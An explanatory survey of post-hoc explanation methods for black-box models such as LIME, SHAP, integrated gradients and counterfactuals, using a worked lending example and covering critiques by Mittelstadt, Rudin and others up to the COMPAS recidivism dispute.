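# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models: approximation, evidence and use in deployment

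## What post-hoc explanations are and how they are computed

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and online platforms use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, how ill a patient is or whether a review is malicious. Many of these models are black boxes: people cannot follow how they get from input to output, either because there are too many operations or because the owner keeps them secret. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged. They examine how its output depends on its input and summarise the pattern in a short, readable form, such as a list of the facts that counted for and against a loan applicant. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, are available as free software and work with almost any model. Researchers disagree about whether the results are good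 evidence of why a model refused someone, and whether they are useful to the person the decision is about.

Simple models don't need post-hoc explanations. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much income, for example, contributed to a score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For a complex model, they used an "explanation model", which they defined as any interpretable approximation of the original and which is usually called a surrogate model. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, still treat an explanation as a transparent model that closely approximates the black box over a suitable region of inputs.

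*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) distinguishes local explainability, which concerns the model's behaviour for one input, from global explainability, which concerns the model as a whole. Local and global explanations of the same model can differ. For example, income may decide most of a lender's cases but make no difference to an applicant whose debts disqualify her at any income.

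An explanation's fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well it matches what the model does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, requires at least local fidelity, meaning that an explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input being explained. The paper adds that complete fidelity is often impossible without a complete description of the model. A readable explanation of a complex model therefore leaves something out, and the methods differ in what they leave out.

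### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It starts from one input, say a loan application, and generates thousands of altered copies. It sends each copy to the black box and records the score. It then gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and fits a linear surrogate to the weighted scores. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

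where $f$ is the black box, $g$ the surrogate, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ a simplified yes-or-no description of that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ its weight. A further term keeps the surrogate small, in practice by capping the number of features it may use. The coefficients of the surrogate are the explanation. This makes LIME a feature attribution method, one that gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction.

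The explanation depends heavily on details that the formula leaves open. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME's default software for numerical tables, the kind of data that lenders hold. The software first divides each feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the reference data. To make an altered copy, it independently picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin, so the copies lose any correlation between, say, income and rent. The weight of a copy is $e^{-k/(2\nu^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of features on which the copy falls outside the applicant's bin and $\nu$ is a bandwidth. With the default bandwidth, which the paper gives as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, a copy that falls outside the applicant's bin on every feature still has about half the weight of a copy that shares all her bins, so the neighbourhood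 is loose.

They showed that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, however, they found artefacts that may mislead. They also proved that the explanation depends only on the bins into which the applicant falls, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model accepts one and rejects the other. A small change that moves an applicant across a bin boundary can produce a completely different explanation.

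The width of the neighbourhood can even change whether a feature appears to raise or lower the model's output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a curve of one variable, around the same point but over ranges of different widths, and some lines sloped up while others sloped down. They compared this to a driver asking which way is north. The helpful answer depends on how far the driver means to go, because a road that starts out northwards may double back.

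### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find one employee's fair share, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and average the differences. In SHAP the features take the place of the employees and the model's score takes the place of the profit. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

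$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over the groups of features that do not contain $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are "present". If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when feature $i$ is added.

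The contributions of all the features, added to a base value (the score with no feature present), equal the model's actual score for this person. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property, give a missing feature zero, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes to depend on it more. They also showed that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values under a particular choice of weights. SHAP is therefore also a linear surrogate. It is exact at the person's own input and at the input with every feature absent, where the weights are infinite, and approximate between them.

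A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so an explanation method has to define what an "absent" feature means. The simplest choice, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, replaces the missing value with the one from a chosen reference input, the baseline. Two other choices average over many reference people. The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values, while the conditional version draws them only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features.

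This choice changes the attributions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 for the same man in an equivalent model if they code male as 1. Conditional values spread credit among correlated features. They gave body mass index high importance in a mortality model that did not use it, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Marginal values avoid this problem, but computing them involves testing the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in reality. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) concludes that changing the background dataset changes the quantity being estimated, not just how well it is estimated. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method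 in this family depends on such assumptions.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. In a model with $d$ features, each feature requires $2^{d-1}$ groups, or more than half a billion when $d = 30$. Software therefore samples the groups or uses the structure of particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### Gradients

For neural networks and other models with smooth outputs, using the gradient is faster. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the score would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount. The gradient plays the same role as the coefficients in a linear model, and training software computes it anyway.

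Its weakness is that it describes one point only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the whole reason that the score is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

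$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, much as SHAP values do. The two methods can still divide that difference differently. For example, if the score is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the input is 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign the whole score to the first number, while the Shapley rule splits it in half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

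### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation does without shares altogether. It describes a changed input, close to the original, for which the model would have decided differently. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the method, give the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such an input $x'$ for a person $x$ and a desired score $y'$, they solve

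$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term pushes the model's score towards the target, and the second keeps the changed input close to the original. In practice, a program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

How to measure "close" is again a choice. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance examination. With ordinary squared distance, the program produced impossible values for race, such as 0.3 when only 0 and 1 were allowed. After they restricted race to permitted values, the program produced a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student. Scaling each feature by its usual spread brought the grades back to a normal range. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute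 changes, each divided by that feature's typical variation, because this tends to change only a few features.

Programs do not always find the closest input with a different outcome. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest such inputs, from weak ones, which need only have a different outcome.

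### Two lending models and one refusal

A small example shows how the methods compare. A lender rates each applicant's income and debt as sound (1) or unsound (0), and approves anyone with a score of 0.5 or more. Model A gives a score of 1 only if both factors are sound. Model B gives half a point for each sound factor.

| Income | Debt | Score under Model A | Score under Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
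| unsound | unsound | 0 | 0 |
| sound | unsound | 0 | 0.5 |
| unsound | sound | 0 | 0.5 |
| sound | sound | 1 | 1 |

The applicant is unsound on both income and debt, so the lender refuses her under either model. The SHAP baseline here is an applicant who is sound on both and scores 1. SHAP replaces the baseline's values with hers one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the change in score for each factor. Under Model A, the first replacement lowers the score by 1 and the second leaves it unchanged. Each factor therefore changes the score by −1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of −0.5. Under Model B, each replacement lowers the score by 0.5 in either order, so both factors again get −0.5.

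The explanations are identical, but if she clears her debt and nothing else changes, Model B gives her 0.5 and the lender approves her, while Model A still gives her 0.

The attributions are correctly calculated and still identical, because the two models agree at the baseline and at the applicant, and each treats income and debt alike. Any method whose attributions sum to the gap of −1 and that divides it equally between interchangeable features must give each feature −0.5 in both models. Integrated gradients gives the same result if the features vary continuously and A multiplies them while B averages them. A plain gradient at the applicant's position does differ between the models, at 0.5 for each feature under B and zero for each under A. But a reader who is told that neither feature has any influence under A is unlikely to guess that she needs to improve both.

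The tie depends on the baseline. If the reference population contains all four combinations equally often, the SHAP values are −0.125 for each factor under A and −0.25 for each under B. The split between the two factors is still even, however, and a reader may see only the split. One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed expresses Shapley values as percentage shares of the decision. In that format, the explanation for both models is 50% income and 50% debt.

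Larger models behave in the same way where features interact. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that when a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature receives an equal share of the score, even if one value is far larger than the rest. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), again with features that average zero. All three features get the same attribution, although a change in $x_2$ or $x_3$ moves the score twice as much as the same change in $x_1$. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives a theorem that SHAP can fully represent a model only if the model's features do not interact. The sign of a Shapley value also does not show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score. Kumar and colleagues construct a score that peaks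 when a feature equals 1. A person at the peak gets a large positive Shapley value for that feature but would lose points by increasing it.

A LIME-style linear surrogate, fitted to the four combinations with equal weights, reproduces Model B exactly, with a slope of 0.5 for each factor. For Model A, the best fit has the same two slopes but starts from −0.25. It predicts −0.25 for the applicant, whose true score is 0, and its R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, is 2/3. Applying the lender's threshold to the surrogate's scores still reproduces all four of Model A's decisions. The surrogate's fidelity to Model A is therefore perfect when measured by decisions but mediocre when measured by R-squared, and the slopes, which are what a user would see, are the same for both models.

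The slopes for the two models differ more when points near the applicant get heavier weights. If each changed factor cuts a point's weight to a tenth, the slopes for Model A fall to about 0.09, while those for Model B stay at 0.5. The prediction for the applicant also improves, to about −0.01, but R-squared drops to 1/6. As the neighbourhood narrows further, Model A's slopes approach zero, because changing any one of her factors alone makes no difference. With the default bandwidth, however, they are about 0.42, close to Model B's.

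Counterfactuals distinguish the two models directly. Under Model B, the nearest approved applicant differs from her in one factor, since the lender would have approved her if either her debt or her income had been sound. Under Model A, the nearest approved applicant differs in both. This works only if the search finds the nearest case. An applicant sound on both factors is a valid weak counterfactual under either model, so a program that returned that applicant could give the same explanation for both. Having only two candidate models also helps. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, gradients and SHAP values no longer narrow down a model's behaviour on other inputs when the candidates can be arbitrarily complex.

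### Three separate questions

Everything so far concerns what the model computed. A person who receives a refusal may also want to know whether the decision was right, or whether the model reflects the world. Even a completely accurate explanation of the computation can leave both questions open.

Suppose the lender uses Model B and the applicant's file contains a stranger's debt. An explanation that attributes −0.5 to debt is accurate, since the model did subtract half a point for it. The decision is still wrong, because she would have scored 0.5 with the correct entry. The explanation may help her if it leads her to check the entry, but even an explanation perfectly faithful to the model would not show that the entry is false.

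LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals examine the model's scores without checking them against what borrowers later did, so they cannot show whether unsound debt really goes with missed payments. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a well-known case in which a pneumonia model assigned a lower risk of death to patients who also had asthma, probably because those patients had received the quickest treatment. A faithful explanation would list asthma as a factor that lowers the risk. This would describe the model accurately but would be dangerous as medical guidance. However, a doctor who saw the explanation might stop the hospital from using the model.

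A model can also reach correct answers for reasons that will not hold on other data. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a feature of that collection rather than of the subject.

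Causal language easily blurs these questions. An attribution of −0.5 to debt does not show that debt causes default. Chen and colleagues point out that the interventions behind marginal Shapley values change the model's inputs, not the circumstances those inputs record. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals, which describe how the model's output depends on certain facts and require no knowledge of real causes. If an analyst sees a strange factor at the top of the list, the fault may lie in the lending model or only in the explanation, and the explanation does not show which. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a model's errors from those of the attribution method.

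## The view that an explanation is a simplified model of the model

In an influential criticism of post-hoc methods, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that most research on explainable AI fits simple models to complex ones and calls the results explanations. They consider these results more like scientific models than explanations. Such a model helps people who know where it fails, but misleads those who think it describes how the black box works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still describes the field similarly, as using a second, approximate model whose values and variables must differ from those of the first.

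### The comparison with scientific models

The main example for this view is Newtonian physics. Schools teach it first, and engineers rely on it for most everyday work, but it becomes inaccurate at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites would be too inaccurate if their designers ignored general relativity. General relativity and quantum physics are also models, each extremely accurate in its own domain and unreliable outside it. Scientists accept such limits, as in the statistician George Box's maxim "All models are wrong, but some are useful," because a description of every subatomic particle in a physical system would be impossible to compute or understand.

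To use a wrong model safely, a person has to know which parts of it to believe. Mittelstadt and colleagues take a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Positive analogies are properties the model is known to share with its target, negative analogies are properties known to differ, and neutral analogies are properties nobody has checked yet. Suppose a linear surrogate approximates a lender's model near one applicant. If tests confirm that the lender's score falls there as debt rises, the surrogate's downward slope for debt is a positive analogy. The surrogate's constant slope is a negative analogy if the lender's model is curved. Whether the surrogate holds for someone with twice the income is a neutral analogy until somebody tests it. An applicant who receives only a list of coefficients cannot tell the three kinds apart.

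A surrogate's simplicity, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there also trade off against one another. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a version of this in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of a given kind could achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate of that kind fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $d$. Model A in the lending example approves only applicants who are sound on both income and debt. For linear surrogates of Model A, $d$ is 0.25, so any linear surrogate must miss the true score of at least one of the four possible applicants by at least 0.25.

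The comparison with physics is imperfect in two ways. A lender owns the black box and can run it on any input, whereas physicists have no copy of the true laws to check their models against. Errors in a surrogate should therefore be easier to find than errors in a physical theory. But a surrogate is also further removed from the world. It only has to match another model, whereas Newton's laws gained acceptance by predicting how real objects move.

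Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better methods cannot close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Scientists judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows how the phenomenon works, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not reveal the mechanism. It could suggest a hypothesis, which scientists would then have to support with independent theory or experiments.

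### Choices hidden in a simple model

Mittelstadt and colleagues support the comparison by showing how much a linear approximation depends on decisions that its reader never sees. One difficulty is curvature, which makes the approximation depend on the size of the change tested. They borrow an example from Tim Miller, who reviewed studies of how people explain things. Someone told that a creature has six legs and four wings concludes that it is a bee. If she then learns that it has three wings, she will probably think that the bee has lost one, but if it has two, she may decide that it is a fly. A method that tests only the loss of one wing would therefore find wings irrelevant, although testing the loss of two would show that they matter. Gradients avoid the need to choose a size by considering only infinitesimal changes, but Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that this means fitting a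 model to a domain of size zero. The result can be unstable and predicts little.

The effect of one feature can also depend on another. The same person will call the creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. Procedures differ in how much of her belief they attribute to each feature. If we start from the bee and change the legs first, her answer changes only when we remove the wings, so the wings get all the credit. In the opposite order, the legs get all of it. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature half. If we change each feature separately and then restore it, neither gets any credit. A linear model cannot represent that both features must change, which is also what an applicant needs to know under Model A.

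Someone also has to choose the baseline that stands in for an absent feature. Zero is a natural choice for the number of times a word occurs in a document. But a loan model accepts only valid salaries, so the method must compare an applicant's salary with another salary, and it is unclear which. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of salary. If an applicant earns £30,000, her salary contributes +0.1 against a baseline of £20,000 and −0.15 against a baseline of £45,000. Both figures are correct, but her salary appears to count in her favour under the first baseline and to be a reason for refusal under the second.

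The problem remains when the average is the baseline. Chen and colleagues show that in a linear model, a feature whose value equals the average gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. The same happens with images, where a method can only recolour a pixel, not remove it. Grey pixels appear to have no effect when the baseline is grey, and colour appears to have no effect when the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours but loses the texture.

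Methods that average over real people instead of using one baseline also involve choices. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that the conditional version credits features that a model does not use. It also gives all features equal credit, regardless of the model, when nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this.

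Even after a baseline is chosen, an explanation method needs a rule for which altered inputs matter most. With 30 features, each either kept or switched to its baseline value, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. A linear surrogate has only 31 adjustable numbers, so in general it can match only 31 of the combinations exactly. LIME gives more weight to combinations close to the original input. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, uses only changes to one feature at a time from the original. SHAP averages the effect of switching a feature over all combinations of the others. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that none of these schemes is better than the others a priori.

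Their account needs two corrections. They describe SHAP as weighting all combinations uniformly, but it does not. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the weight of a group of $s$ features out of $d$ as

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

This weighting favours groups with very few features or nearly all of them. With ten features, a group of one gets 70 times the weight of a group of five. Han and colleagues also find that DeepLIFT does not perform local approximation in their sense. They associate one-at-a-time changes with occlusion, a simpler method that removes each feature in turn. Neither correction affects the main argument, because the schemes still differ and the model being explained does not determine which to use.

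### When an approximation is acceptable

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider approximations extremely useful for domain experts who know where they break down, and for technicians with a clearly defined and tested remit for using them. Within its domain, a surrogate can offer more than an explanation of one decision, because the user can also use it to explore what would happen if the data were different. But they complain that researchers generally avoid testing their approximations and mapping out where they hold. They want organisations that give an approximation to an affected person to state its limitations, the domain it covers and the reason for choosing that domain.

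Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose a way to maintain and document a surrogate over the life of a black box. Their surrogate must reproduce every recorded output, and it is revised by a published procedure when a new case contradicts it. They take this standard from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a theory must fit all observations but need not be true of what can't be observed. They therefore do not claim to have found the black box's real reasoning.

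They tested the idea on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. The surrogate consists of rules that initially use at most three measurements each. If two animals match on the measurements in use but the network classifies them differently, the program raises the limit by one and rebuilds all the rules. The final rules must match the network on every recorded case, whereas ordinary surrogate modelling allows some error there. But this match is guaranteed only for recorded cases, and a what-if question usually concerns an unrecorded one. The program also uses LIME scores to identify the important measurements, so its rules depend on LIME's settings.

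Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that even a well-documented local explanation provides no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy or acceptable. It describes only the part of the model that bears on one decision. For example, a lender's model might treat one applicant sensibly but apply an absurd rule to people in another income range, and the first applicant's explanation might not show that rule.

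Günther and colleagues prove that their result about arbitrarily complex models also holds for large collections of explanations. Even many gradients, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals together rule out no pattern of predictions on a finite sample of other cases, beyond what the predictions themselves rule out. A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. This undermines the common practice of averaging many local SHAP values to get a global picture. The theorem concerns only what a user can exclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable. Explanations become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a decision tree of limited depth.

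### Contrastive, selective and interactive explanation

To find an alternative for affected people, Mittelstadt and colleagues turn to Miller's review of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, often because the outcome was unexpected. A refused applicant, for example, wants to know why the lender did not approve her. People expect one or two causes, chosen to suit what they already know and care about, rather than a complete list. They also explain things in conversation, so the listener can object or ask for more. Miller and two colleagues had also checked a reading list on explainable AI and found that none of its papers used social-science research on explanation.

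Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that explanations for affected people should likewise be contrastive, selective and interactive. Counterfactual explanations, which the same three authors had proposed two years earlier, are contrastive by design. Another contrastive method, by David Martens and Foster Provost, finds the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as pornographic. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that a program can compute such alternatives exactly. If it finds a changed loan application that the model approves, anyone with access to the model can confirm the approval by running the model on it, without relying on a surrogate that might fit the model poorly.

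This exactness applies only to the one input the program returns, which may not be the closest one with a different outcome. Günther and colleagues show that if a counterfactual is provably the nearest, every input closer to the original must get the original decision, so the explanation describes a whole region. Without that guarantee, it gives the decision for only one input, and if the model is complex, the decisions for nearby inputs can't be reliably inferred from it. In their example, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes its decision again a short distance from the counterfactual. An applicant who learns that the lender would have accepted her on £45,000 therefore cannot infer that it would have accepted her on £46,000.

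Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual may also be irrelevant to what a person wants to know, in which case she cannot use it to judge, for instance, whether the decision was justified. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that advice on getting a loan should leave out age, because nobody can become younger, while a person who suspects age discrimination needs a counterfactual that includes it. They doubt that counterfactuals are the right tool for understanding a model, because each one gives so little information about it.

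Selectiveness brings back part of the original problem, because a lender that names one or two causes omits the rest, as a surrogate does, and decides which to omit. Mittelstadt and colleagues recognise that the lender may want to build trust while the applicant wants to understand, and that the lender could pick the explanation least likely to provoke a challenge. It could, for example, name a postcode that stands in for a legally protected characteristic. They hope that dialogue will limit this danger, because the applicant could ask about other alternatives and dispute the justification, but they leave this as a goal for future research and do not present a system that achieves it. Miller's evidence also mostly concerns explanations between people, so it does not show that software would work better by imitating them.

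### Is "approximation" the right word?

Mittelstadt and colleagues' description suits LIME well, since LIME explicitly fits a surrogate. Gradients and SHAP values are less clear cases because each is, apart from sampling error, an exact measurement of a narrowly defined quantity. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore compares explanations to statistics such as the mean or the median. A country's average income, for example, is an exact measure of one property of its incomes, not an inaccurate model of all of them.

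Freiesleben and König make a similar point when they list "XAI methods can be wrong" among the field's misconceptions. They hold that the methods correctly describe certain formal aspects of a model, and that the difficulty is in interpreting the result. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, also reject the idea that there is one true explanation for a method to approximate.

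The two descriptions can both be right, however. Han and colleagues prove that eight popular methods all amount to fitting a linear model to the black box. The methods differ in the inputs they use and in whether they match the black box's scores or its slopes. Five of them show the range:

| Method | Inputs used for the fit | Quantity to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | combinations of kept and removed features, mostly close to the original | scores |
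| SHAP (regression version) | combinations that keep very few or nearly all features | scores |
| Occlusion | changes to one feature at a time | scores |
| Gradient | a neighbourhood that shrinks to a point | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | a straight line from the baseline to the input | slopes |

The same gradient can be an exact measurement or a rough approximation, depending on its use. An engineer can use it to find exactly which feature the score is most sensitive to at a given input. An applicant who uses it to predict what would happen if she paid off her whole debt is treating it as a model of a wider region, and her prediction may be badly wrong.

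An exact statistic is also of limited use if nobody knows how to interpret it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic is reliable in practice only if it has a clear relationship to an intuitive question. Counterfactuals have this relationship, because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Feature attributions mostly lack it. They are supposed to show which features were important, but different methods give very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, for which mathematicians proposed several definitions that turned out to be equivalent.

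*The many Shapley values for model explanation* undercuts one possible defence of SHAP, which is that its axioms single out one correct method. The paper calls this uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because there are many ways to apply the Shapley value to a model and they give very different results. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also trace the field's problems to badly defined questions. They report that popular methods systematically assign importance to features that are independent of the prediction target. A model may still use such a feature, for example to cancel out noise in another one. The attribution would then be true of the model but a poor guide to what matters for the outcome.

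These arguments weaken the claim that explanations are always inaccurate, but they support the warning about giving them to lay people. In the lending example, paying off the debt would secure approval under only one of Models A and B, yet their SHAP values were identical. Those values were already exact, so a more precise calculation would not have helped the applicant. Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations to be useful mainly to experts, but they single out counterfactuals as a method that people can interpret without special training. Their division is nearly the same as that of Mittelstadt and colleagues, although they consider the similarity between human and algorithmic explanations superficial.

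### The critique since 2019

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, put less weight on approximation. They find it ironic that researchers respond to complex models by adding another layer of complex methods, but unfaithfulness is only one of the seven faults they list. An explanation may also be irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary, cherry-picked or too revealing. In their credit-scoring examples, an unfaithful explanation cites stable employment, which the model does not use. An unstable one names different important features when the lender reruns SHAP with a different random seed. An unnecessary one lists 100 features for an applicant who only needed to earn $200 more. They warn that such faults can lead to wrong decisions, discrimination, manipulation and breaches of privacy, and can make people reject a useful model.

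They separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse the two. For them, a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, and the fit depends on that person's goals and circumstances. But Freiesleben and König warn that researchers who aim for intuitive explanations may fit them to people's expectations instead of to the model.

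Martens and colleagues also find faults in counterfactuals, although two of them, Martens and Provost, developed the website method that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her with an income above $3,000, the statement may be exact, but it discloses the bank's threshold. In another of their examples, a lender tells an applicant that she would have needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but deliberately withholds that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. The second example shows that a lender can mislead an applicant with an accurate counterfactual, though both examples are invented and are not evidence of how often lenders behave this way.

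## The view that interpretable models should replace explained black boxes

If every simple explanation of a complex model leaves something out, an organisation can avoid the problem by choosing a model that needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin urges organisations to use inherently interpretable models, whose own computation people can follow, in bail, parole, medicine and other areas where a bad decision can do serious harm.

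An interpretable model may be a short list of if-then rules or a scoring system that adds up a few points. One of Rudin's examples uses five items to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, as does an age of 18 to 24 at release, while an age of 40 or more subtracts one. Anyone with the prisoner's file can check the total. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

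### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can have perfect fidelity. An explanation that did would compute the same thing as the black box, and the organisation could use it instead. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it for some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with 90% of a model's decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and someone who receives a single explanation can't tell whether her decision is among them.

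This argument works against surrogates that could replace the model. It does not rule out true partial statements about a model, such as a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals is that the change that counts as smallest varies from person to person and may depend on facts missing from the lender's database.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both simple and faithful is usually NP-hard or worse, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Oh still defends approximate explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses. Finding the best small model, as Rudin's alternative requires, is also computationally hard in general.

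A surrogate can fail by predicting a different output from the black box, and comparing the two on enough cases will reveal this. It can also predict the same output from different features, which is harder to detect. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and ignores race. Because both features correlate with race in American data, a surrogate that uses race could match most of the predictions and wrongly give a defendant's race as the reason for her score. Someone with access to the model could expose the mistake by changing only the race entry and running the model again, but outsiders who study a secret model can't do this because they have only its recorded scores.

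### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example of this failure is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) fits a logistic regression to 6,172 of these defendants. The regression estimates the probability $p$ that COMPAS rated a person as medium or high risk:

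$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.526+0.477\,\text{black}+1.308\,\text{under 25}-1.356\,\text{over 45}+0.269\,\text{priors}+\dots$$

The remaining terms cover sex, other ethnic groups, the type of charge and whether the person was arrested again. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony and not arrested again, the formula gives 18%. For a black man with the same record, it gives 26%. This is the source of ProPublica's widely repeated finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal. The figure depends on the comparison. If both men have ten prior offences, the formula gives 76% and 84%, a relative difference of 10%.

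Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reran ProPublica's regression and also found a large coefficient for race. They deny that this shows COMPAS uses race, because they think ProPublica's formula handles age wrongly. To see how COMPAS treats age, they found the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores mostly had no criminal record before their current arrest, so little except age should have affected their scores. The formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners multiplies age by a constant, so these lowest scores should have fallen along a straight line, but they fell along a curve. On the COMPAS scale for violent crime, each extra year lowers the score by 0.205 up to about age 22, by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48 and by 0.026 after that.

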